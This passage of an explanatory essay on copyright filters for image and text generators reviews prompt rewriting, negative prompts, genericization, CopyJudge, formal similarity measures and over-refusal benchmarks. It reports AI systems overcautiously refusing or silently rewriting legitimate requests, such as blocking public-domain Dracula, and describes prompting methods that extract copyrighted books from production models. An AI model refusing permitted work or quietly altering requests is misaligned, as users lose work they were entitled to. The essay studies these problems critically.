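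- **DETECT** is the number of the 50 characters that appear recognisably in the pictures. OpenAI's GPT-4V did the judging and was right about 82.5% of the time.
- **CONS** measures whether a picture keeps the general traits requested. For Mickey Mouse, another model estimated the probability that the answer to "Does this figure show a cartoon mouse?" was yes. The score is the average over all the characters.

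A system that drew a grey square every time would have a perfect DETECT score of 0 and a terrible CONS score, so neither score means much alone.

One treatment was prompt rewriting, in which a language model replaces the user's request with a description that is supposed to be more generic. DALL·E already did this, and He and colleagues imitated it with DALL·E's own instructions. The other was a negative prompt, a text that lists what should stay out of the picture. Most image generators of that time were diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove some of it at each step. With a negative prompt, the model makes two predictions at every step, $e_{+}$ from the wanted text and $e_{-}$ from the unwanted text, and combines them:

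$$e = e_{-} + \omega\,(e_{+} - e_{-})$$

A common value of $\omega$ is 7.5. The model then starts from the unwanted prediction and moves towards the wanted one by 7.5 times the difference between them, which takes it well past the wanted one. Nothing changes where the two predictions agree. If the wanted text is "plumber" and the unwanted text is "Mario", this should push the picture away from whatever makes Mario different from other plumbers.

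The table gives results averaged over three runs for Playground v2.5, the model studied most closely. The negative prompts used for these results contained the character's name and ten associated keywords.

| Prompt | Negative prompt | Characters detected, out of 50 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character's name | None | 30.33 | 0.75 |
| Character's name | Name and keywords | 20.67 | 0.72 |
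| Rewritten | None | 14.33 | 0.80 |
| Rewritten | Name and keywords | 4.33 | 0.81 |

Rewriting alone more than halved the detections but left about 14. The rewritten prompt for Mario helps to explain why. It omits his name but keeps much of his design, describing a middle-aged Italian man with a bushy moustache, a red shirt, blue overalls and a red cap. In general, the rewritten prompts that failed contained more of the words associated with the character in captions than the ones that worked.

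Adding the negative prompt reduced detections to about four. Consistency did not fall, probably because the rewritten prompts were more detailed than a bare name. But CONS is easy to satisfy, since a picture of any cartoon mouse gets full marks, whatever else the user wanted.

These results are from 2024, on models that are now old, and they varied between models. The combined treatment reduced detections from 33 to fewer than 2 on Stable Diffusion XL, but only from about 28 to 11 on a video model. Every prompt was an attempt to get a protected character, so the experiment doesn't show how the same treatment would affect someone who asked for Dracula, or for a mouse character of their own.

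The most serious limitation is that the system has to know which character to avoid. When He and colleagues used only the words "copyrighted character" as the negative prompt, the number of detections stayed at 30.33. They assumed that another component would supply the name, which is easy if the user has typed "Mario" but harder if the user has typed "videogame, plumber". The closeness of a description's embedding to that of the character's name is only a moderate guide to whether the description will produce the character. From 100 descriptions of each character, He and colleagues took the closest and the furthest by this measure. The closest produced 24 of the characters and the furthest still produced 16.

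Wang and colleagues avoid this guesswork by checking the generated picture. Their system blocks prompts that contain a protected name and passes the rest through unchanged. A model that can read images then looks at each picture, and if it recognises a protected character, the system generates the picture again while steering away from that character. For prompts without a name, the system therefore responds to expression rather than ideas, because it leaves a picture of a plumber who isn't Mario unchanged. The checking model must have seen a character before to recognise it, so the system will protect Mario better than a character from a small publisher.

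Another improvement is to rewrite less of the prompt. *CopyJudge* (2025) has a language model leave the prompt as it is where possible and tone down only the details unique to the protected image. *AMCR* (2025) divides a prompt into labelled parts and removes or replaces the risky ones. Both are closer to how a court separates the protected elements of a work from the rest.

### Choosing the most ordinary picture

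Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, start from the rule that ordinary elements get little or no protection. Their method, genericization, makes several pictures from the same prompt and gives the user the one that is closest to all the others. If $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the pictures, it chooses

$$y_{\text{generic}}=\underset{y_i}{\arg\min}\;\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} d(y_i,y_j)$$

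Here $d$ is the distance between two pictures, which can be 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The formula calculates each picture's average distance from the others and takes the smallest.

Suppose a generator draws four plumbers. A, B and C are different men with moustaches, and D is Mario. The distances in this table are invented.

| | A | B | C | D (Mario) | Average distance |
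|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.37 |
| **B** | 0.2 | – | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| **C** | 0.3 | 0.2 | – | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| **D (Mario)** | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | – | 0.60 |

The user gets B. The system rules out Mario because he is unlike the rest. It doesn't need to recognise him or have him on a list, so the method could in principle protect obscure characters as well as famous ones.

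Genericization goes wrong when most of the pictures show the same character. If three of the four pictures show Mario and are 0.1 apart, and the fourth shows a different plumber and is 0.6 from each of them, then each Mario's average distance from the other pictures is about 0.27 and the other plumber's is 0.6. The formula therefore picks a Mario. Chiba-Okabe and Su acknowledge this problem and found that "Italian plumber" was strongly associated with Mario. So genericization alone fails where indirect anchoring is strongest.

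They therefore built PREGen, which rewrites the request into a clean description and then into many slightly different versions. It generates a picture from each version, with a negative prompt, and returns the most ordinary one. Compared with rewriting and negative prompts alone, PREGen cut the rate of copyrighted characters by more than half when users named a character and almost eliminated them when users didn't. But it reintroduces the need to know which character to avoid, because it relies on something else to provide a suitable negative prompt. It also has to generate many pictures for each one it returns.

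A deeper objection is that genericization rejects unusual pictures, while copyright forbids only copied ones. If the model draws a plumber made of stained glass who resembles no existing character, genericization will reject it for being unusual, just as it rejects Mario. A user who wanted a conventional plumber for a safety leaflet would not mind, but an artist looking for a new character would keep getting the most conventional of the available drawings.

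### Newer ways to steer

Adding instructions to the prompt takes little effort. Sarna, Li and von Gablenz (2025), in *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*, tested this on the same 50 characters. Their task instruction asks for an entirely original creation with inventive shapes, different colours and fantastical clothing. They also tried chain-of-thought prompting, which lists steps for the model to follow and ends by asking it to make sure the image is legally distinct. Human judges decided which images infringed.

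On Stable Diffusion 2, the task instruction alone reduced infringing pictures by 85%, but on the newer Stable Diffusion 3 the reduction was only 8%, possibly because larger models have memorised characters more firmly. Combining the instruction with rewriting and a negative prompt brought the reduction to 98%. The instruction seems a useful addition to the other methods but a poor substitute for them. An obvious side effect is that someone who asks for a plumber may get one in fantastical clothing.

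Roy and colleagues mix the user's prompt with the rewritten one instead of replacing it. If $\phi_p$ is the embedding of the original prompt and $\phi_r$ that of the rewritten prompt, the generator works from

$$\phi_{\text{mix}}=(1-\alpha)\,\phi_p+\alpha\,\phi_r$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the picture is generated from the original request, and at $\alpha = 1$ only from the rewritten one. In tests on a generator called Flux, using descriptions of cartoon characters, raising $\alpha$ from 0.6 to 0.7 cut detections from 8 to 3 and increased consistency from 0.70 to 0.74. At 0.75 there were 2 detections, but consistency fell to 0.67. An operator can therefore choose how much of the original request to give up. However, a picture took 185 to 251 seconds with the whole system, compared with 36 to 57 seconds without it.

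*Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (Tan, Cai and Asif, 2026) describes a method that checks a picture while the generator is still making it. At each step, the method estimates what the finished picture will look like, and another model judges how likely it is to contain something on a blacklist. The method pushes the picture away from that thing only if the probability is above one half. It can intervene early because a famous face can be visible after 10 of 50 steps. The method increased the time to make a picture from 4 seconds to about 7 or 10, depending on the judging model.

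In principle this suits the plumber well, since a prompt that wasn't going to produce Mario would go through unchanged. But Tan and colleagues tested it on nudity and on real people such as Taylor Swift and Tom Cruise, not on copyrighted characters. When they blocked one celebrity, the others were still recognisable. The effect on ordinary pictures varied by model. A standard measure of how far generated pictures differ from real photographs (lower is better) barely changed on an old version of Stable Diffusion, but rose from 29 to 56 on version 3 while the method was guarding against nudity. That score nearly doubled on everyday image captions, though Tan and colleagues describe the decline in quality as slight.

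### What silent changes cost

A refusal annoys the user but is at least visible. If a system rewrites the request or steers the image without saying so, the user gets something they didn't ask for and may blame the model or their own wording.

Roy and colleagues unintentionally show how rewriting a request can block an idea. They imagine a user asking for a portrait of a girl with pearl earrings in a system that forbids pearl earrings. The language model changes the request to a young woman "adorned with a unique ornament". Their list of protected concepts included famous paintings, so they presumably had Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring* in mind. Vermeer painted it in about 1665, and nobody holds a copyright in it. Even if someone did, the earrings would be an idea that anyone may draw, yet the system removed them, and they were the one specific thing the user asked for.

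Such errors are also harder to count. Hoag and colleagues could measure refusals because each one produced an error code. If Sora had quietly turned Dracula into a pale nobleman with no fangs, the request would have counted as a success, and there would have been no error message to post on Reddit. A company could cut its refusal rate to zero this way and still block as many ideas as before.

Replacing a character without telling the user can also be worse than refusing when the user has a right to the original. A studio employee with a licence for a character has no use for a lookalike, and a teacher who wants Shepard's Pooh has no use for a generic bear. These users need to know what the system changed so that they can explain what they meant.

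Operators can avoid much of this by making the smallest change that works and telling the user about it. If the generator gives a vampire the breastplate of old church keys from a studio's film, it can redraw him without the breastplate and keep the castle, cape and fangs. It could add a short note saying that the costume was too close to one in a particular film. The user can then ask for different armour, or point out that the system has confused the film with something else.

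## Comparing an output with a protected work automatically

Before a system can redraw a vampire without a studio's breastplate, it has to work out that the breastplate belongs to the studio and the castle doesn't. Researchers have tried to automate the comparison between an output and a protected work in several ways, from searching for identical sentences to defining copying mathematically. Software can now compare two works fairly well, but it is much less reliable at excluding the features that anyone may use, and a filter that fails to exclude them will block ideas.

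### Matching against a reference set

The simplest method compares each output with a stored collection of protected works, called a reference set. For text, the software looks for shared wording. The BLEU measure counts shared sequences of up to four words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. For images, the software can compare pixels, or embeddings from a model trained to recognise altered copies of a picture.

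Matching text suits works with thin protection. A news article that mainly reports facts is protected only against near-verbatim copying, so a filter that searches for its sentences and ignores its subject draws the line roughly where a court would. Novels are harder to protect this way because someone can retell the whole story in new words.

In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) trained a small language model on translated passages from Dutch literature written before 1900, until it reproduced them almost word for word. They then applied "unlearning", further training meant to make the model lose particular works. Exact matches with those works fell to zero, and the word-overlap scores BLEU and ROUGE-L fell from nearly 1 to between 0.15 and 0.20. Another language model's scores for similarity in plot, character and setting also fell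 sharply, to averages of 0.15 to 0.35. But some outputs still counted as very similar or nearly identical to the original, especially in their characters and fictional worlds. A filter that only matched words would probably have let those through.

### Memorisation and copying

Engineers often build or test such filters by finding out what a model has memorised. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) define the term for lawyers in *The Files are in the Computer*. A model has memorised a piece of training data if one can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. They call it extraction when a user deliberately obtains such a copy, and regurgitation when the model produces one regardless of what the user intended.

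Haviv and colleagues argue that memorisation is neither sufficient nor necessary for infringement. It isn't sufficient because models also memorise things that copyright doesn't protect. Their examples include phone numbers and the plain mannequin that online shops use to display T-shirts, which has arguably become too generic and functional to protect. It isn't necessary because a model can draw Mario in a new pose without reproducing any picture it was trained on.

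A reference set made up of whatever a model has memorised would therefore cause both kinds of error, blocking the mannequin and missing the new Mario. An operator can avoid some of these errors by recording, for each item, which parts are protected and how close a copy has to be.

Cooper and Grimmelmann also claim that a model that has memorised a work is itself a "copy" of it under copyright law. Haviv and colleagues reject this claim. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over articles that ChatGPT had reproduced, OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated the system. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that a toothpick also contains the day's lead article, if you measure it in the right units and translate the result. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that a model, unlike a toothpick, is much better at producing some texts than others because of what its makers trained it on.

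Haviv and colleagues object that people who extract a text usually supply some of the information themselves. In one experiment, researchers obtained passages of *The Great Gatsby* by prompting a model with other passages from the book. A PDF is a copy because ordinary software can open it, but an encrypted PDF arguably isn't if nobody has the key, even though it contains the same information. The objection seems weaker when a model produces far more than the user could have supplied. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering 95.8% of one book almost verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although most attempts on books still in copyright yielded 10% or less.

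Filtering outputs doesn't settle whether the model itself is a copy. If Cooper and Grimmelmann are right, a company whose filter caught every copied sentence would still have the copy inside its model, though they take no position on whether that copy would infringe. The two sides are much closer on outputs, since both accept that an output can be a copy and that a copy doesn't always infringe. Cooper and Grimmelmann mention checking outputs against a database of copyrighted works as one way to limit what reaches users. Haviv and colleagues would add that the check has to cover looser imitations of thickly protected works, which a definition limited to near-exact copies leaves out.

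### How CopyJudge scores a pair of images

*CopyJudge* tries to follow the three steps from *Computer Associates v. Altai*. It takes a generated image $x$ and a protected image $x_{cr}$, and gives them a similarity score $f(x,x_{cr})$ between 0 and 1. It reports infringement if

$$f(x,x_{cr})>\gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is a threshold. The system assumes that whoever made the image had access to the protected one. It uses vision-language models, which can read both pictures and text. In the experiments they were all versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

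1. **Abstraction.** One model describes both images in words, covering their composition, themes, colours, textures and any unusual elements.
2. **Filtration.** A second model removes whatever it classes as unprotected and lists the original elements that remain.
3. **Comparison.** Three models receive the images and the lists. Each gives a similarity score, a confidence level and a reason, then sees the others' answers and can revise its own. This "debate" ends when the scores are close enough together, or after five rounds. Another model then combines the answers into a final score.

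The models that do the scoring also see examples of how people rated other images.

The main test used 4,000 pairs of images from the D-Rep dataset, each made up of a real image and a generated one. People had rated the similarity of each pair from 0 to 5, and pairs rated 4 or 5 counted as infringing. The researchers also collected 120 generated images based on ten cartoon characters and ten famous artworks, and labelled half as infringing. The table compares the system's accuracy with that of three of the five older methods they tested. SSCD is an embedding method for finding altered copies, and PDF-Emb is a specialised model trained on 36,000 other D-Rep pairs.

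| Method | D-Rep | Cartoon characters | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 27.4% | 51.7% | 50.0% |
| SSCD | 43.7% | 58.3% | 90.0% |
| PDF-Emb | 79.9% | 61.7% | 81.7% |
| *CopyJudge* | 75.7% | 91.7% | 93.3% |

The D-Rep result is less impressive than it looks because, judging from the published scores, only about 27% of the pairs counted as infringing. A program that never reported infringement would therefore have been right about 73% of the time. Pixel distance did so badly because its threshold made it flag almost every pair.

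For a filter, the two kinds of error matter more than overall accuracy. *CopyJudge* doesn't report them separately, but they can be worked out from its accuracy and its F1 score, a common measure for classifiers:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of infringing pairs the system caught, $FP$ the number of legitimate pairs it flagged, and $FN$ the number of infringing pairs it missed. Of every 1,000 D-Rep pairs, about 268 were infringing, and the system misclassified 243. Given its F1 score of 0.51, it caught about 127 of the infringing pairs and missed about 141. The other 102 errors were false positives, about 14% of the 732 legitimate pairs.

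The same calculation for the cartoons and artworks gives nine misses and no false positives in 120 images. In one correct result, the system compared two muscular, green-skinned characters, a superhero in torn trousers and a fantasy warrior with mystical clothing and weapons. It scored the pair at only 0.37 and labeled green muscular characters a common trope. A filter should not block a shared idea like this one. But the researchers picked the legitimate images by hand, and some were easy to clear, such as an abstract kaleidoscopic design compared with a classical painting. They also chose each method's threshold to maximize its F1 score, apparently on the same images they reported results for.

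D-Rep has a different weakness. Its labels record how similar two images looked to people, who may count features that copyright doesn't protect. People gave one pair the top rating of 5, but the system gave it a 2, with the explanation that the subject was the same but the pose, clothing and setting differed. Copyright doesn't protect a person's face, so the system's rating may have been closer to the law than the label.

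### Who decides what to filter out

In *CopyJudge*, a language model decides which elements anyone is free to use. Its prompt describes these elements as "likely unprotectable under copyright law" and gives four examples: generic concepts, common patterns, functional aspects and elements from the public domain. The model has no list of older works to consult, and no lawyer checks its answer.

The artwork test suggests that this step doesn't work reliably. At least eight of the ten artworks are in the public domain, including the *Mona Lisa*, Botticelli's *The Birth of Venus* and Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The test used three images labelled as infringing for each artwork, so at least 24 of those 30 images copied public domain paintings. A correct filtration step would have removed everything taken from those paintings and left nothing to compare. Instead, the test credited the system for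 flagging the copies. In one published example, the system gave a stylised version of an artwork a score of 0.9 and cited the original's "iconic nature". A filter that worked this way would block copies of the *Mona Lisa* for the same reason that Sora's filter blocked Dracula.

The system also made mistakes with stock scenes. It gave 4 out of 5 to two pictures of colourful cobbled streets with bright façades, which people had rated 1. It scored them this high even though, according to the system's own explanation, they probably showed a common cultural scene, which made infringement less likely.

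In a test on 200 D-Rep pairs, showing the model examples of human ratings helped at least as much as adding the court's steps of abstraction and filtration. A single model with no extra steps was right 73.7% of the time and had an F1 score of 42. Adding the court's steps raised accuracy to 76.5% and F1 to 45. Adding the examples instead raised accuracy to the same level and F1 to 48.

Automatic comparison is difficult partly because two works alone can't show which of their elements are standard. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) similarly criticises the courts' own tests for relying on a subjective impression of two works instead of measuring where a work stands in a larger collection. A judge can at least hear from an expert on vampire films. A language model has probably learned a good deal about them too, but it may confuse famous elements with common ones.

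PSALM, Scharrenberg and Sun's system for comparing texts under European law, handles stock elements differently. A language model makes ten assessments. Six measure similarity in features such as plot, characters and narrative voice. The other four cover possible defences, and one of these rates how far both texts rely on genre conventions, stock characters and familiar plot devices. Nothing is removed before the comparison, so somebody still has to decide how far a high rating for stock elements excuses a high rating for plot similarity. The system also counts similar writing style towards infringement, which would fit American law poorly.

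To validate the system, Scharrenberg and Sun wrote 50 pairs of texts with a known degree of similarity. For every assessment, at least 92% of the scores were within 0.1 of the intended value on a scale from 0 to 1. They regard this as evidence that the measurements are stable, but not that a court would agree with them. They trust the system less on borderline cases, where a filter most needs help, than on cases of very high or very low similarity.

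Speed is another obstacle. *CopyJudge* took almost 89 seconds per pair, most of it spent on the debate. At that rate, comparing one output with 10,000 protected images in turn would take about ten days. Newer models may be much faster, but an operator would still need a quick search to find the few works worth comparing.

### How much one work helps to make another

Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022), in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, propose a mathematical version of the comparison step. They measure how much shorter a computer program that produces the later work can be if it has access to the earlier one, with the unprotected material available in both cases. A program's effective length is its size in bits plus the logarithm of its running time. Including running time discourages programs that try every possible text until one fits.

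Let $x$ be the original work and $y$ the alleged copy. The background $bg$ contains the unprotected parts of both works, along with any other relevant material that is free to use. $LK(y\mid bg)$ is the lowest cost of any program that produces $y$ from the background alone. The similarity is the amount saved by also having $x$:

$$DerSim(x,y\mid bg)=LK(y\mid bg)-LK(y\mid bg,x)$$

Suppose $x$ is the script of the vampire film with the speech about clocks, and the background includes castles, black capes and a fear of sunrise. A generated scene $y$ repeats the speech with new staging. The figures here are invented and ignore running time. Without the script, the shortest program that produces $y$ needs 1,000 bits for the staging and 4,000 for the speech. With the script, the program can copy the speech using a 50-bit instruction, for a total of 1,050 bits. The similarity is 5,000 − 1,050 =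 3,950 bits.

If the scene has the same castle, cape and sunrise but a new speech, the program needs 5,000 bits with or without the script, so the similarity is 0. The stock elements don't count because neither program needs any bits for them.

Unlike word matching, this measure would still give a translation of the speech a high score, because a short program can translate the original. It also handles merger without a special rule. If the background lists eight sensible ways to word a contest rule, a program needs only three bits to choose one, since $2^3=8$. Copying Morrissey's version could therefore save at most about three bits.

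But the result depends on what the parties include in the background. If they left out the castle, cape and sunrise, the second scene might take 5,600 bits without the script and 5,030 with it, a similarity of 570 bits that comes entirely from stock elements. Scheffler and colleagues leave this decision to people. Both sides have to agree on the background before using the measure, and a court settles what is protected.

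No program can calculate the lowest possible complexity in general, so Scheffler and colleagues would have each side submit its own program. The copyright owner writes one that uses $x$, the defendant writes one that doesn't, and the court compares the complexity of the two. Scheffler and colleagues deliberately set no cut-off for infringement. This might work in a lawsuit, but a filter has no opposing parties to submit the programs.

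They apply the measure to well-known cases, including *Baker v. Selden*, the jewelled bees and *Altai*, and it agrees with the rulings. However, the alleged copier won every dispute they work through, and they assume at key points that the original would have saved very little. The examples show how to express a ruling in these terms but don't test whether the measure would give a high score to a work that a court found infringing.

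### A clean room for generative models

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) gives a definition based on whether a careful user of a model can be confident of not copying anything by accident. It doesn't involve comparing two particular works. The term "clean room" comes from a method that engineers use to make compatible products. One team gets a description of what a product does but never sees the product itself, so any likeness in what they build must be their own work.

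Two functions connect the mathematics to the law. $SubSim(w)$ is the set of all works substantially similar to a work $w$, and $ideas(w)$ is a description of the ideas in $w$ that anyone may use. Cohen takes both as given and writes, "We never actually compute SubSim nor ideas."

Suppose a company trains a model on a dataset $D$. For any copyrighted work $c$, imagine a second model trained the same way on $scrub(D,c)$, which is the dataset without $c$ or anything derived from it. Let $\tau$ give the probabilities of what a user ends up making with the real model, and $\tau_{-c}$ the probabilities for the same user with the second, clean-room model. A user is $\beta$-blameless if, for every $c$,

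$$\tau_{-c}\big(SubSim(\mathcal{C}_{-D}\cup\{c\})\big)\le\beta$$

$\mathcal{C}_{-D}$ is the set of copyrighted works that left no trace in the dataset. In words, the user would have at most a probability $\beta$ of imitating a work that the clean-room model never had access to. The training method is $(\kappa,\beta)$-clean if every such user has at most a probability $\kappa$ of imitating any copyrighted work with the real model:

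$$\tau\big(SubSim(\mathcal{C})\big)\le\kappa$$

$\mathcal{C}$ is the set of all copyrighted works. Both conditions must hold regardless of what else the user knows, including the ideas of a protected work.

If a user types "videogame, plumber", a model trained without Mario might draw something like him once in a million attempts, so the user is blameless with respect to Mario for $\beta=10^{-6}$. If the real model draws Mario nine times out of ten, the training method isn't clean for any reasonable $\kappa$, and the model is at fault. Another user might describe Mario's cap, moustache and overalls in such detail that even the model trained without Mario would draw him. That user isn't blameless, so the definition's guarantee doesn't apply to them. The definition separates these two requests about as well as any rule could, but it depends on someone having already decided which pictures are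 substantially similar to Mario.

Cohen also shows how a prompt that contains only ideas can lead a model to output protected expression. A model could store every work in its training data under a description of the work's ideas. Someone who asked it for rhyming advice about getting through life, facing loneliness and taking charge of one's actions would then get the whole of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* An earlier mathematical definition of copyright protection, called near access-freeness, allows such a model. Cohen's definition rules it out under mild assumptions.

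There is one known way to meet the definition. Differential privacy is a method of training that limits how much any single item can affect the model. Its parameter $\varepsilon$ sets the limit, and lower values are stricter. If no copyrighted work contributes to more than one item in the dataset, and $N$ works contribute to the dataset in total, then the user's risk is at most roughly

$$\kappa\approx e^{\varepsilon}N\beta$$

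With $\varepsilon=5$ and $N=200{,}000$, someone who accepts a 10% risk for a wedding toast would need a $\beta$ of about 3 in a billion. Cohen gives about one in a million for this example, which doesn't follow from the formula. Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a $\beta$ between one in a million and one in a billion, but admits he has no good argument that people can avoid being influenced by works they know.

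The condition on the dataset is even harder to meet. The internet is full of pictures of Mario, and the dataset could keep only one. Cohen considers this hopeless for the huge datasets used to train general-purpose models, but possible for the few tens of thousands of items used to adapt an existing model. The approach therefore offers little help with the famous characters that most copyright filters are meant to block.

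Comparing outputs with those of a clean-room model is still useful for reviewing individual cases. Haviv and colleagues recommend asking whether similar outputs would arise without access to the original work. An operator can't retrain a large model for every complaint, but could give the same request to an illustrator who doesn't know the character, or to a small model trained on licensed pictures. For example, if they also draw a plumber with a moustache, the moustache is weak evidence of copying.

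### What still needs a human decision

The methods automate different parts of the legal test.

| Method | Removing unprotected elements | Comparing what remains | Deciding how much is too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching against a reference set | Skipped, unless the operator marks the protected parts | Automated for near-exact copies | The operator sets a cut-off |
| *CopyJudge* | Automated, but unreliable | Automated | A threshold fitted to labelled images |
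| Scharrenberg and Sun | Rated separately, not removed | Automated | Left open |
| Scheffler and colleagues | Assumed: the parties and the court do it | Calculated from programs that the parties write | Left to the court |
| Cohen | Assumed: the law supplies the ideas | Assumed: the law supplies the similar works | Assumed for each work; the user chooses an acceptable risk |

None of them does the filtration step reliably. An operator could have people do it in advance, since each protected work needs it only once, plus updates. For the vampire film, a reviewer would record whether each element, from the castle to the breastplate, is protected. A quick embedding search could then flag the film as a possible match for a new video, and a vision-language model could compare the video with only the protected elements.

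Nobody appears to have tested this combination. Applying it to a studio's whole catalogue would be expensive, but an operator could begin with the characters that users request most often. For public-domain works such as *Dracula* and the *Mona Lisa*, the record would be very short because they contain no protected expression.

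## Measuring how often legitimate requests are blocked

An operator who gave a filter a record of each work's protected elements would want to know whether it now blocked fewer legitimate requests. The operator can't tell this from the share of all requests blocked, because that also depends on what people ask for. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of the requests that would copy protected expression and 10% of the legitimate ones. If 5% of all requests would copy protected expression, the filter blocks 14% of all requests. If 60% would, as might happen on an app where most people are making famous cartoon characters, the same filter blocks 58%.

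The false positive rate avoids this problem because it is the share of legitimate requests that a filter blocks. But it still depends on which legitimate requests the tester chooses. A filter that refuses every request for a vampire will have a false positive rate of zero on a thousand requests for bowls of fruit. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) describes a similar effect in safety testing. In its experiment, researchers gave models that read both text and pictures harmless prompts with a blank image attached. The image did not increase refusals of neutral instructions, but it greatly increased refusals of harmless prompts that sound toxic, so a tester using only neutral prompts would have missed the problem.

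The legitimate requests therefore need to cover the same subjects as the restricted ones. The tester also has to run both sets, because a filter that never blocks anything has a false positive rate of zero.

### Image prompts that only sound harmful

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests how often image generators block legitimate requests. It contains 4,600 benign prompts and 1,785 harmful ones in nine categories, including copyright, privacy, violence and self-harm.

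Cheng and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to turn an existing collection of harmless questions that chatbots tend to treat as harmful into requests for pictures, and to write variations. For example, a question about using copyrighted characters in classroom writing exercises became a request for a visual guide to using well-known characters in writing prompts. For violence and discrimination, the original questions were too mild or too odd, so Gemini wrote new prompts from instructions and examples. Gemini then discarded the prompts it classified as harmful, and software removed near-duplicates. Another model responded to each remaining prompt eight times, and only those it refused often enough stayed in the test, which for copyright meant at least once.

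Gemini created the harmful set by changing benign prompts just enough to make them harmful. For example, a request for a bloody dagger in a stage production of *Macbeth* became a request for a photograph of a crime scene with a blood-soaked dagger next to a body.

The test includes only benign prompts that had provoked refusals, so the results show how generators handle difficult prompts, not how often they refuse ordinary users. Cheng and colleagues ran a smaller version, with about 200 benign and 200 harmful prompts per category, on four generators. They tested OpenAI's DALL·E 3 twice, once on the ChatGPT website (with 100 prompts of each kind) and once through the API, the interface for software developers. The table shows the copyright results.

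| Generator | Benign prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, website | 47% | 72% | 25 |
| DALL·E 3, API | 5.5% | 34.5% | 29 |
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 9.5% | 14.5% | 5 |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 3% | 11.5% | 8.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.5% | 0% | −0.5 |

The last column shows refusals of harmful prompts minus refusals of benign ones. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) applies the same measure to AI systems that check documents, subtracting the rate of false alarms from the rate of correct catches on matched items. A filter that refused prompts at random would score about zero, however many it refused.

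The website refused more than eight times as many benign prompts as the API, but was no better at telling benign prompts from harmful ones. With so few prompts, the difference between gaps of 25 and 29 could easily be chance. Cheng and colleagues suspect that both versions used the same filters and that the website applied a stricter policy. If so, OpenAI had mostly changed the cut-off on the same score. Imagen did worse than the DALL·E API, refusing more benign prompts and less than half as many harmful ones.

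Across all nine categories, systems that were safer on harmful prompts, meaning they more often refused or produced a harmless picture, also tended to refuse more benign prompts. Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.898 between the two, where 1 means the rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. They describe this as a fundamental trade-off between safety and usefulness.

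That conclusion seems too strong. The figure appears to combine results from different subjects, so part of it may reflect topics that most companies filter strictly, such as sex. Ranking the five systems by their overall averages alone gives a correlation of 0.7, which is weak evidence from so few systems. A correlation between existing systems also doesn't show that nobody can build a better one. For illegal activities, two systems refused a higher share of benign prompts than harmful ones. The DALL·E website refused 74% of the benign and 67% of the harmful prompts, and FLUX refused 72.5% and 58.4%. They refused a benign prompt for a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes but accepted the harmful version, which showed smugglers charting the routes in a dimly lit warehouse. A company whose filter makes that mistake can block fewer benign prompts and more harmful ones at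 the same time.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether rewriting benign prompts to sound safer would prevent refusals. They tested prompts about sexual content and illegal activities but not copyright. For illegal activities, Imagen's refusals fell from 48% to 2% and the DALL·E website's from 74% to 3%, but human reviewers found that only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. Imagen had accepted 52% of the original prompts, so although it refused almost none after the rewriting, it gave at most 44% of users what they had asked for. For sexual content, 66.2% of the rewritten prompts kept their meaning, and Imagen still refused about half of them.

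Most examples in the copyright category are requests to use existing works for a good purpose, such as "educational games using well-known copyrighted characters to teach writing skills". Cheng and colleagues assume that educational use is fair use, the American defence that permits some copying without a licence. An educational purpose supports that defence but doesn't guarantee it, so a company that refuses to draw Pikachu for a spelling game may be applying the law correctly.

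Three AI models also judged the pictures generated from benign copyright prompts. By majority vote, they marked between 2% and 24.5% as harmful, depending on the generator. Either some of the prompts and pictures were not benign or the judges were too cautious. Gemini was too cautious when it selected the prompts. Of 100 sampled copyright prompts, people considered 88 benign, but Gemini labelled 18 of those harmful. Its filtering therefore removed some legitimate prompts that look like infringement, which are the most important ones for measuring wrongful blocks.

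The category is also of little use for evaluating concept-level filters, because most of its prompts don't ask for generic themes such as a plumber in a video game. In a variation, Cheng and colleagues had Gemini write prompts for a policy that allows only works by dead authors, and it suggested *Hamlet*, Mozart and Van Gogh. Those are good examples of public-domain material, but the rule is a poor guide to copyright, which usually lasts decades after an author's death. The generators are also out of date, since DALL·E 3 appeared in 2023.

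### Books in and out of copyright

Books make it easier to decide which requests are legitimate, because a book's copyright status depends mostly on dates. *LLMs and Memorization* (Mueller, Görge and colleagues, 2024) compared how seven chatbots treated 20 copyrighted books and 20 in the public domain, all popular and originally in English. The copyrighted books included *The Catcher in the Rye* and the first Harry Potter novel, and the public domain books included *Moby Dick* and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The writers of the public domain books had all died before 1954, so the copyrights had expired under European law.

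The chatbots received 1,147 prompts based on the same templates for both sets. Some asked for the entire first chapter, some supplied a sentence for the chatbot to continue, and a few told it to pretend that the year was 2090. All asked for as much of the original text as possible. Software then looked for passages of more than 160 characters, a limit borrowed from German law, that matched the book apart from isolated words. $R$ is the average number of characters per book in such passages. Mueller and colleagues measured specificity, meaning how far a safeguard holds back restricted material while leaving comparable free material alone, by dividing one average by the other:

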